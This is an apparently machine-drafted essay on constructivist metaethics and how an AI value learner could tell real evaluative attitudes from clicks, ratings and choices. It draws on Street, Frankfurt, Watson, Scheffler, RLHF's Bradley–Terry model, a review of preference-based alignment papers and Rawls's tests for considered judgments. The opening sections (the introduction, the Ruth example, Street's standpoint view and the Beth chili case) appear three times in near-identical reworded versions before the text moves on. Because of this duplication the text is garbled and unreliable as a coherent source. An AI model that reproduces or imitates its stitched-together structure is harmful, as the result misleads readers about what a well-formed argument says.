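# Which Human Data Count as Evaluative Attitudes When an AI Constructs Values

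## Constructed values and the data an AI has to build them from

Constructivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which truths about value depend on what people already value or judge, and on what those attitudes commit them to. The view has a use in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. If it is right, engineers could "encode the procedure, not the content", in the words of *The Specification Trap* (2025), and nobody would have to write out the correct values beforehand. But the procedure has to start from people's attitudes, and an AI system has no direct access to those, only records of what people clicked, chose, rated and wrote.

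Suppose the records belong to a hospital pharmacist called Ruth. Between midnight and two she scrolls through videos of strangers arguing. She gives a delivery app five stars, mostly to get rid of the pop-up. In messages to her sister she calls their mother's church a waste of Sundays. On a quiet afternoon a friend asks her what matters in her life. After some thought, she names her mother's company, a decent night's sleep and people treating each other kindly.

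Most constructivists would put only some of these into a procedure for constructing Ruth's values, though they disagree about which. The alternative is to include everything and leave the sorting to the procedure.

### What constructivists start from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that if there are truths about what people ought to do, they are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. This definition is mostly negative, and constructivists usually make it positive by appealing to a procedure. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, illustrates this with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls. If several people make a series of fair bets, any final distribution of the cash is fair, because there is no standard of a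 fair result apart from the betting. A constructivist of this kind treats justice, morality, or all reasons for action in the same way. Rawls's own procedure is the "original position", in which imaginary representatives choose principles of justice without knowing whom they represent.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that this "proceduralist characterization" is inadequate and offers a "practical standpoint characterization" instead. A standpoint, as Southwood reports her view, is a set of values or evaluative judgments, and the truths about a person's reasons are whatever follows from within it. On this view, the original position is only a device for working out what follows from the standpoint of people who accept liberal democratic values. The nature of valuing itself determines what "follows" from a standpoint. Street describes a man who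 says that he has every reason to get to Rome immediately, that he must buy a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason to buy one. She concludes that he does not sincerely hold all of this, because anyone who really thinks he has reason to reach an end also thinks he has some reason to use the necessary means.

The dispute matters for Ruth because the two pictures differ on what can correct poor data. On the procedural picture, an engineer might hope that a good enough procedure will correct it. On the standpoint picture, only the rest of Ruth's standpoint can correct it, and if enough of the data never expressed her view of anything, the constructed values will be somebody else's.

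That danger is greatest for the Humean versions, of which Street's is the best known. Humean constructivists begin from whatever a particular person happens to value, her "evaluative starting points", and deny that reason alone adds any moral content. They accept the consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an ideally coherent Caligula: if he values making people suffer, and nothing else he values tells against it, he has reason to do it. (Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard argue instead that anyone who values anything must value humanity.) A Humean procedure therefore has no independent moral check to catch a bad input, so its inputs must be states of really valuing something, which is more than wanting or choosing it.

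An AI also needs to know how deeply a person holds each attitude. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life.

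## Constructed values and the data an AI has to build them from

Constructivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which truths about value depend on the people who do the valuing rather than existing independently of them. Constructivists think these truths follow from what people already value or judge, once someone has worked out what those attitudes commit them to. The view has a use in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. If it is right, engineers could "encode the procedure, not the content", as *The Specification Trap* (2025) puts it, without first writing out the correct values. But the procedure needs people's attitudes as input, and an AI system has no direct access to these, only records of what people clicked, chose, rated and wrote.

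Suppose the records belong to a hospital pharmacist called Ruth. She scrolls through videos of strangers quarrelling between midnight and two. She gives a delivery app five stars, mostly to get rid of the pop-up. She calls their mother's church a waste of Sundays in messages to her sister. A friend asks her on a quiet afternoon what matters in her life, and after some thought she names her mother's company, a decent night's sleep and people treating each other kindly.

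One could put all of these into a procedure for constructing Ruth's values and let the procedure determine how much each one counts. Most constructivists would include only some of them, though they disagree about which.

### What constructivists start from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism mostly negatively, as the view that if there are truths about what people ought to do, they do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Positive definitions usually refer to a procedure. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* explains the idea with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls. If several people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is, because there is no standard of a fair result apart from the betting.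 A constructivist of this kind treats justice, or morality, or all reasons for action, in the same way. Rawls's own procedure is the "original position", in which imaginary representatives choose principles of justice without knowing the personal characteristics of the people they represent.

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that this "proceduralist characterization" is inadequate and offers a "practical standpoint characterization" instead. A standpoint, as Southwood reports her view, is a set of values or evaluative judgments, and the truths about a person's reasons are whatever follows from within it. On this view, the original position is only a device for working out what follows from the standpoint of people who accept liberal democratic values. The rules for what "follows" come from the nature of valuing itself. Street gives the example of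 a man who says that he has every reason to get to Rome immediately, that he must buy a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason to buy one. She argues that he does not genuinely judge all of this, because anyone who really takes himself to have reason to reach an end also takes himself to have some reason to use the necessary means.

The dispute matters for Ruth because the two pictures differ on what can correct flawed data. On the procedural picture, an engineer might hope that a good enough procedure will correct it. On the standpoint picture, only the rest of Ruth's standpoint can do so, and if enough of the data never expressed her view of anything, the constructed values will be someone else's.

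That danger is greatest for Humean versions of constructivism, such as Street's. Humeans begin from whatever a particular person values and deny that reason alone adds any moral content, whereas Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who values anything must value humanity. Humeans therefore accept that an ideally coherent Caligula who values making people suffer has reason to do it, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Because a Humean procedure has no independent moral check on bad inputs, its input has to be actual valuing, which is more than wanting or choosing.

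The data also have to include how deep each attitude goes. A seminar handout on Street's work, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street's solution is to favour the judgment that is more deeply Beth's own. Depth depends on how strongly she holds a judgment and how central it is to everything else she judges. The handout's objection is that this rule is itself a substantive view about what matters, and I see no easy way around that for anyone who hopes to code the procedure.

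## Constructed values and the data an AI has to build them from

Constructivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which truths about value do not exist independently of people, but follow from what people already value or judge and what those attitudes commit them to. The view has an obvious use in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. If it is right, engineers could, in the words of *The Specification Trap* (2025), "encode the procedure, not the content", and would not have to write out the correct values beforehand. But the procedure needs people's attitudes as input, and an AI system has no direct access to these, only records of what people clicked, chose, rated and wrote.

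Suppose the records belong to a hospital pharmacist called Ruth. Between midnight and two she scrolls through videos of strangers arguing. She gives a delivery app five stars, mostly to get rid of the pop-up. In messages to her sister she calls their mother's church a waste of Sundays. On a quiet afternoon a friend asks what matters to her, and after some thought she names her mother's company, a decent night's sleep and people treating each other kindly.

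Most constructivists would put only some of these data into a procedure for constructing Ruth's values, though they disagree about which. The alternative is to put in everything and let the procedure sort it out.

### What constructivists start from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism mostly negatively, as the view that if there are truths about what people ought to do, they do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. The usual positive version appeals to procedures. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* explains the idea with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls. If several people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is, because there is no standard of a fair result apart from the betting. A constructivist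 of this kind treats justice, morality, or all reasons for action in the same way. Rawls's own procedure is the "original position", in which imaginary representatives choose principles of justice without knowing the personal characteristics of the people they represent.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that this "proceduralist characterization" is inadequate and offers a "practical standpoint characterization" instead. As Southwood reports her view, a standpoint is a set of values or evaluative judgments, and the truths about a person's reasons are whatever follows from within it. On her view, the original position is only a device for working out what follows from the standpoint of people who accept liberal democratic values. The rules for what follows come from the nature of valuing itself. Her example is a man who says that he has every reason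 to get to Rome immediately, that he must buy a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason to buy one. Street argues that he does not genuinely judge all of this, because anyone who really thinks he has reason to reach an end also thinks he has some reason to use the necessary means.

The dispute affects whether an AI can construct Ruth's values from poor data. On the procedural picture, an engineer might hope that a good enough procedure will correct for the flaws. On the standpoint picture, only the rest of Ruth's standpoint can correct for them, and if enough of the data never reflected any view of hers, the constructed values will be somebody else's.

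That danger is greatest for Humean versions of constructivism, such as Street's. Humeans begin from whatever a particular person happens to value and deny that reason alone adds any moral content. They accept that an ideally coherent Caligula who values making people suffer has reason to do it, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, arguing that anyone who values anything must value humanity. Because a Humean procedure has no independent moral check that would catch a bad input, its input has to be valuing proper, which is more than wanting or choosing.

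The input also has to include how deep each attitude goes. A seminar handout on Street's work, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long, healthy life. Unknown to her, the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street's solution is to favour the judgment that is more deeply Beth's own, where depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgments. The handout's objection is that this rule already takes a substantive view of what matters. Even someone who accepts the rule needs to know how strong and how central each attitude is, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

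Rawls starts instead from considered judgments, which are moral judgments that people make under conditions that favour judging well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these judgments may concern a single case or a general rule, and the person actually holds them, whereas principles are candidate representations of her outlook. The encyclopedia's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes Rawls as writing that "we must have some material, as it were, from which to begin". For his theory of justice, that material includes ideals of the citizen and of society, which the procedure does not produce.

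Ruth's afternoon answer looks like a fair candidate for either kind of input, and her scrolling looks like a poor one. But some constructivists would accept more kinds of input. Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, lists desires, preferences, plans and choices among the possible starting points, and reads Jean-Paul Sartre as starting from choice, "if we can call that an attitude". Southwood objects that the standpoint characterisation excludes David Gauthier, whose theory begins from desires and ordinary factual beliefs. Someone could therefore use Ruth's choices as input to a procedure and still be a constructivist, but this would be a particular philosophical position that needs a defence. As *The Specification Trap* points out, behavioural data cannot determine which constructivism is correct.

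### What a value learner does

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from human data so that it can act on those values. The data can be any observable signal, such as a click, a choice, a rating or a sentence. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes) under which the behaviour would make sense.

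The method that matters most for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its two stages. Annotators see a query with two candidate answers and pick the better one, and from many such picks the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Then they adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

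P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, that rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to about 95%. Only the difference between the scores affects these probabilities. Training finds the scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. Each answer's score is a single number, so it goes up whether an annotator liked the answer because it was true or because it was short.

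The formula is a special case of a more general assumption about human choice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses as Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better by her own standards. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches always taking the best option. With two options and β = 1, this reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose an annotator picks A 73% of the time. A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 fits that rate, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. We can't tell from her picks alone whether she cares slightly and chooses carefully or cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, so somebody has to settle this by assumption.

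### Evidence of an attitude and the attitude itself

A constructivist procedure takes in evaluative attitudes, which are states of mind in which a person takes something to be good, bad, important or a reason for acting. A signal is a piece of data that such a state may or may not have produced. It can be evidence of an attitude without being one, as a cough can be evidence of an infection. This is also true of flattering signals, such as what Ruth told her friend, which is a sentence rather than an attitude and might have been showing off.

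So every use of human data needs a measurement model, a set of assumptions that link the signal to the attitude. Bradley–Terry can serve as one. What the data show depends heavily on these assumptions. If people mostly watch what they think is worthwhile, Ruth's two hours of watching strangers quarrel show that she values quarrels. If tired people watch whatever is hardest to stop watching, the same two hours show almost nothing about her values, though they may show that she needs the sleep she says she wants. A developer who puts viewing time straight into the procedure is making the first assumption without stating it.

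A person's preferences are distinct from the evidence for them, even if a preference simply is a pattern in someone's choices. A strict believer in revealed preference, the economists' idea that what people choose shows what they prefer, might define preferences that way and reject the distinction. But the pattern would have to cover the choices Ruth would make rested as well as tired, alone and in company. One app's log from after midnight is a small and unrepresentative sample of those choices.

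Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make a related point about annotation in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They argue that researchers must ask whether people's responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes counting something as a value only if it came from grappling with moral situations or if people accepted it as justifying action. Ruth's remark about her mother's company might meet this condition, but her five-star rating would not. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has a programme that starts from preferences inside people's mental models. All of these approaches take more work than logging clicks, which may be part of why they are rarer.

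### Preferences as the default

Much alignment research skips this step by treating preferences as the values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and find three assumptions in it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means maximising preference satisfaction, and that AI systems should align with the preferences of one or more people. In a longer version of their argument, they add the psychological claim that a utility or reward function models human behaviour well. They also split the last assumption into two cases, matching the preferences of a single person and satisfying the preferences of many people in aggregate.

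The assumption about representation is the one that bears on Ruth's case. They object that people form preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference is a product of what someone cares about and leaves out most of the content. If they are right, a constructivist who starts from preferences starts too late, after most of that content has been lost. They allow that learning rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. Picking the clearer of two summaries is plausibly such a task, but working out what Ruth owes her mother is not.

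Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the habit is. They chose four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, excluded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines or describes value, whether it treats values as revealed preferences or prescribed principles, whose values it refers to, and whether it relies on maximising utility.

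Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences were used in place of values in 82%, and principles were the basis in 9%. About 90% still treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify which humans' values.

The figure for preferences is more reliable than the figure for definitions. The readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.221. Kappa drops when nearly all the answers are the same, so 0.221 makes the agreement look worse than it was. A version that corrects for the imbalance gives 0.501. On preferences versus principles, the readers agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.467.

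The sample is the bigger worry. Three of the four seed papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them will lean towards training on preferences. Sorting by citations favours older and more fashionable work, and the set includes nothing after 2024. Smart and colleagues do not claim that the sample is complete, and they started partly from the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, so the two works are not independent evidence. The 82% is best read as describing the literature around RLHF, where it is believable, rather than alignment research in general. The questionnaire also offered only two substantive answers on this point, preferences shown in behaviour or abstract principles. A paper that began from people's considered judgments about particular cases would fit neither, so the review cannot show how many did.

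## What it is to value something, as opposed to wanting or choosing it

At one in the morning Ruth wanted to keep scrolling, and she chose to. She may not have valued it, and a Humean constructivist has to decide whether she did before using the scrolling as an input to the procedure. Philosophers have several accounts of valuing. On all of them, a person can crave something without valuing it, but they differ on what people value when they are depressed or when they act better than their principles.

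### Street's account

For Street, valuing something is judging that one has a reason to pursue it, where a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Her *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) sets out what anyone must do to count as making such a judgment, and Sankaran's *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014) collects these requirements. The traveller to Rome broke the one about necessary means. Another is that nobody can judge, in full awareness, that the same fact both is and is not a reason for the same act. A third is that someone who thinks only facts of a certain kind are reasons for something can't count a fact she knows is of another kind as a reason for it. On Street's view, someone who knowingly breaks these rules does not count as valuing the thing at all.

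Desires have no such rules. Ruth can want to speak Italian without wanting to study it at all, and she can want both to stay in and to go out. But if she values speaking Italian and knows that it takes study, she has to see some reason to study, even if she never studies. Street contrasts valuing with mere desire along these lines in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012).

The same commitment covers means that she has never heard of. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street as writing that anyone who judges she has reason to reach an end thereby judges she has reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells Street's example of two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. When each comes across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not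 to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. This helps a value learner, which may know far more than Ruth does about plants or drug interactions, because it could find her values and work out the means itself. But if it attributed to her a value she never held, it would work out the means to that as well, and the more it knew, the more mistaken conclusions it would draw about her reasons.

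Street's rules have an awkward result when judgments clash. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines a café customer who judges, with a clear head, both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. By Street's rules neither is a genuine judgment, so neither gives her a reason, and she seems to have no reason to order either dish, although both are cheap and filling. Street settles some clashes by depth, as with Beth and the chili, but people don't hold convictions about soup deep enough to settle this one. The paper concludes that this lack of reasons is highly implausible. Whether or not this refutes Street's theory, it should worry anyone who would average a person's contradictory answers, because if Street is right, there may be no attitude for the average to estimate.

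Greif challenges the rule about depth, which gives stronger values priority. Suppose Joe cares more about long-term health than about the pleasure of smoking, yet reasons from the pleasure and concludes that he needn't live so long. Joe is still valuing, though badly. So this priority can't be part of what valuing is, as the rule about means is supposed to be, and Street needs some other defence of it. The example also shows that a person can give one of his own values too little weight, so we can learn little about how strongly Joe holds a value from whether he acts on it.

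### Three things or one?

In his seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics*, Selim Berker objects that Street treats valuing something, judging it valuable and judging that one has reason to promote it as the same thing. He calls this assumption controversial, with good reason. Ruth may think birdwatching is a valuable pursuit but not value it herself, and she may value her grandfather's ugly armchair without judging it a valuable chair. She values an old friendship, but the reasons it gives her are reasons to turn up and to keep secrets, and "promoting" is an odd word for doing those things. A survey that asked Ruth what is valuable would record the birdwatching but miss the armchair.

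Berker also complains that the word "judgment" is ambiguous. It can mean the act of judging or the content judged, a mental state or an utterance, a current thought or a standing disposition. The last distinction matters most for Ruth. While she is checking a prescription, she isn't thinking of her mother, so she values her mother's company at that moment only if a judgment can be a disposition.

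A defender of Street can answer much of this. In Street's theory, reasons are always a particular person's reasons. Ruth sees no reason to watch birds herself, whatever she thinks of birdwatching, but she does see a reason to keep the armchair. So the defender can drop "judging valuable" with little loss. She can also replace "promote" with whatever response is appropriate to the thing.

Flossing is harder to explain away. Ruth judges that she has reason to floss, but it would be odd to say that she values flossing, except as a way to keep her teeth. The best defense is probably to stop claiming that valuing is the same as judging that one has reasons, and to claim only that valuing always includes such a judgment and that the procedure needs nothing else. This is a real concession. Grief at losing something, for example, would then count only if it showed up in a judgment about reasons.

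Street has also used a much broader category. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, compiles a list of "evaluative attitudes" from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) and her later papers. The list includes desires, attitudes of approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to experience something as counting in favour of an act, and conscious or unconscious normative judgments. An engineer who treated everything on this list as an input would include Ruth's craving for the next video, whereas Street's 2008 constructivism takes only normative judgments as inputs.

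### Frankfurt, Watson, Lewis and Scheffler

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his craving. The man wants to take the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. He was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, but *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out how the idea extends to valuing. On this view, an agent values the objects of those desires that she backs with a higher-order desire.

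Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad to be moved by it. Scanlon explains that this man takes the drug freely, though he lacks the ability to have whatever will he wants, and the desire that moves him is only by coincidence the one he wants to act on. Complete records of what the two addicts took and when could be identical, but on Frankfurt's account they would still differ in what they value.

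Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should settle what a person values, since it is only another desire. According to *Desires and Beliefs*, Frankfurt eventually answered that the person must be satisfied with the second-order desire, meaning she has no higher-order aversion to it. This ends the regress of ever higher-order desires, but an absence of aversion is weak support. Michael Bratman objected that she might lack the aversion because she was exhausted or depressed.

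Watson's alternative, in *Free Agency* (1975), separates a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The first consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yield her judgments about what to do all things considered. The second consists of whatever moves her to act. His example is a squash player who, while suffering a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but doesn't value doing so even a little. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends she would articulate when she is calm and not deceiving herself, which is roughly what Ruth was doing on her quiet afternoon. He later conceded that he had confused valuing a thing with judging it good, a confusion close to the one Berker finds in Street.

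David Lewis held that a person values something if and only if she desires to desire it, as Jahn and Beck (2023) put it in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*. In his example, an addict who desires a high but wishes he didn't desire it does not value it. This definition of valuing is part of Lewis's larger theory in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), according to which values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions.

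Frankfurt's earlier paper contains a counterexample to Lewis's formula that to value something is to desire to desire it. A doctor who treats addicts wants to feel the craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but has no wish to take it. He desires to desire the drug, yet he values understanding his patients, not the drug. Lewis's defender can reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that the formula should cover only what people want to want for its own sake. That seems right, but it makes valuing harder to observe, because an observer must also find out why the doctor wants the craving.

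Samuel Scheffler, in *Valuing* (2011), thinks that valuing something involves at least believing that it is valuable, being open to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and treating considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. On this account, Ruth doesn't value the birds. She believes they are valuable, but she wouldn't be upset if the reserve closed, and it would play no part in her plans. The unwilling addict doesn't value his drug either. He may feel a great deal about it, but he doesn't think it is worth having or experience his longing for it as appropriate.

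All these accounts therefore agree that the addict doesn't value the drug, provided he means what he says about it. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes his own addiction. He sincerely wanted not to use, and he said so to himself, to the people who loved him and to the professionals who treated him, but he used again and again. If we went by his conduct alone, we would have to say that he was lying to all of them.

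### Wanting and liking in the brain

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found a further split, between wanting and liking. With Terry Robinson, he destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward circuits of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to food without tube feeding. Yet when sugar water was put into their mouths, the rats made the same tongue movements that healthy rats make at a taste they enjoy. In a later experiment, mutant mice with too much dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice, but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

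In Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction, repeated drug use sensitises the system for wanting, so craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

Most of this evidence comes from rodents, and inferring pleasure from a rat's tongue movements is itself a measurement model, though a well-tested one. The experiments didn't look for valuing, and liking shouldn't be treated as the brain's version of it. The squash player might well enjoy hitting his opponent without valuing it. But the experiments suggest that people may keep going back to something without getting any pleasure from it. This undercuts a natural defence of behavioural data, that repeated behaviour at least shows what gives people pleasure. Ruth's two hours of strangers quarrelling may not show that she enjoyed them.

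### Depression

The accounts differ on people who have lost their motivation. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that in some depressions "one sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the desire or strength to pursue it. Smith concludes that someone can judge a thing desirable without wanting it. Such a person is to that extent irrational, but she has still made the judgment. Street could use this conclusion, because she holds that normative judgments motivate by their nature. Without some such allowance, she would have to deny that the depressed person is judging at all.

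Suppose depression has taken away all of a researcher's desire to work, though she would still say that her work matters. On Watson's account, she values it because she would still count it among her ends. Lewis's formula also fits her, since she wants to want to work. Her case is harder for Frankfurt, who held that someone can want a desire to move her only if she already has that desire. His own example was the desire to concentrate on one's work. If she has lost that desire completely, she has no such desire to endorse. On Scheffler's account, she still believes her work is valuable but has lost the emotions that are part of valuing it, so she values it only in part, or did value it and may again.

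Jahn and Beck use a similar case to distinguish two accounts of valuing, a choice they think most of the literature has missed. Barak was once a devoted partner to Abby. After years of trouble he becomes so depressed that he makes no effort over their conflicts, hardly responds to what happens to her and gives her needs no special weight, yet he sincerely asserts that he values the partnership. On what they call the surface-account, valuing is just having enough of the dispositions to act, feel and deliberate that go with it, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the layer-account, valuing is a mental state that represents something as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects. Barak may therefore still value the partnership, and his sincere assertion is evidence that he does.

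A defender of the surface account could reply that depression only masks the dispositions, and that a drug might bring them all back. Jahn and Beck answer that "disposed to give weight to her needs" and "disposed to give weight to her needs when not depressed" are different dispositions, and that people can disagree about which one valuing requires. They don't choose between the two accounts, but they suspect that the choice depends on what we want the concept for.

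A constructivist wants an account of valuing that identifies the attitudes that represent a person, and for that purpose the layer-account looks better in Barak's case. Values constructed from his conduct during the worst months would be those of a man who doesn't care about Abby, and Barak would disown them. But the layer-account relies heavily on what people sincerely assert.

### Huckleberry Finn

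Mark Twain's Huck Finn shows how serious that drawback can be. He is helping Jim escape from slavery, which he believes is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right. Jonathan Bennett, who made the case famous among philosophers in 1974, read it as sympathy defeating a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly later argued that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, an excellent reason, without recognising it as one.

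Watson's 1975 account handles Huck's case badly. The principles Huck would state come from a slaveholding town, so the account counts them as his values and treats his loyalty to Jim as something like the squash player's urge to hit his opponent. Lewis's account, on which valuing something is desiring to desire it, does no better if Huck wishes he didn't want to help. For Frankfurt, the answer depends on which desire Huck wants to act on. Late in the book he decides to save Jim and go to hell for it, which sounds like a second-order volition. On Scheffler's account, Huck has the emotions that valuing involves and treats Jim's interests as reasons, but he lacks the belief that his loyalty is valuable.

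Street's view handles Huck's case better than one might expect. If normative judgments can be unconscious, Huck may judge without knowing it that he has reason to protect Jim. He doesn't hold that judgment and the opposite one together in full awareness, so both can be genuine, and the more deeply held one takes precedence. Smith's distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it also helps. Someone can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, and not care. Perhaps Huck is partly reciting a rule that he recognises but doesn't embrace, though only partly, since he feels guilty about breaking it.

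Sincere avowals can also make the speaker look better than her conduct warrants. Jahn and Beck discuss a teacher who readily asserts that girls and boys can be equally good at maths but keeps overrating the boys and underrating the girls. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who thinks of belief as a pattern of dispositions, holds that there is no clear answer to whether the teacher believes what she says. His opponents say that she has two conflicting beliefs, one guiding her speech and the other her conduct. If valuing works in the same way, some questions about what a person values may not have a yes-or-no answer, and a value learner should be able to record that Huck is divided.

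### A value never put to the test

Ruth would never falsify a drug record to protect a colleague, though no one has ever asked her to and perhaps no one will. None of these accounts makes a past choice a condition of valuing. Even on the surface-account, which ties valuing most closely to behaviour, Ruth can have a disposition that nothing has triggered, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever drops it in water. She may also show it in other ways, such as by getting angry at a news story about a pharmacist who did falsify records. Only someone who equated valuing with choosing would have to say that she has no such value yet.

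But Ruth could be wrong about herself. If she has never faced the choice, she is predicting what she would choose, and a friend who has watched her under pressure might predict it better.

### Marks of valuing

Most of the accounts can accept the following as marks of valuing, though the depressed researcher lacks some and Huck lacks others. Some are much easier than others for an outside observer to detect.

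- The person treats the thing as a reason. An observer can note the reasons that she gives to other people, but not the ones she acts on without mentioning, and some of those she gives may be excuses.
- She endorses her attitude to it, or at least doesn't wish it gone. This is what separates the willing addict from the unwilling one, and it is the hardest mark to see from outside. An observer would have to ask, and trust the answer.
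- She is upset when something threatens it. Distress shows in her face, her voice and her messages. Whether she thinks the distress is appropriate doesn't show, and an addict whose supply runs out is distressed too.
- It lasts. With records over a long enough period, this is the easiest mark to check, provided that the observer doesn't mistake a habit or an addiction for a value, or a bout of depression for the end of one.
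- It guides her deliberation. If she thinks aloud or writes to a friend about a decision, an observer can follow some of this. The options that she never considers, such as falsifying the record, leave no trace at all.

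## Considered judgments: Rawls's seven tests and a system that claimed to follow them

Most of the marks of valuing are hard to see from outside. Considered judgments look easier for a value learner to identify, because Rawls's tests for them mostly concern circumstances, such as what the judge had heard and what she stood to gain. Rawls set out the tests in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), while looking for a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. He thought philosophers could find principles of justice by studying how sensible people settle conflicts, just as they find the rules of inductive logic by studying how sensible people judge what the evidence supports.

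Suppose two technicians in Ruth's pharmacy, Dee and Martin, both want Christmas off. Only one can have it, and they ask Ruth to decide.

### The competent judge

Rawls began with the person judging. Ruth needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumed that moral insight doesn't require exceptional intelligence. She has to know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, as well as the facts of this case.

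She must also be reasonable. A reasonable person, for Rawls, uses the ordinary standards of evidence in deciding what to believe. She looks for reasons on each side of a moral question and will reconsider an opinion when someone gives her a new argument. She tries to know her own biases and allow for them, without assuming that her judgment will inevitably be biased anyway.

The most demanding requirement is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Ideally, Ruth has experienced them herself. If Dee wants to spend Christmas with her children and Ruth has none, Ruth has to imagine what that means to Dee without judging its worth by her own preferences. She must then consider each interest as carefully as if it were her own.

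Rawls admitted that these tests are vague, but he refused to sharpen them by defining competent judges by their conclusions. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges seem to apply them, and the argument would be circular if applying those principles was what made a judge competent. He also called it a mark of ideology to define competence by race or class, since neither has any known connection with coming to know something.

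### Seven conditions on the judgment

A competent judge can still judge badly at the end of a night shift, so Rawls put seven further conditions on the judgment itself.

The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of her verdict, and she must not stand to gain from it. If Dee is the manager's niece, or if Ruth will have to cover the missing shift, her verdict doesn't count. Rawls set these conditions because fear and partiality are recognised obstacles to justice, and he wanted to exclude every judgment in which someone weighs her own interests.

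The case has to be an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. Rawls preferred cases that are fairly easy and likely to come up in ordinary life, because people have had a chance to reflect on them, as most have with holiday rotas.

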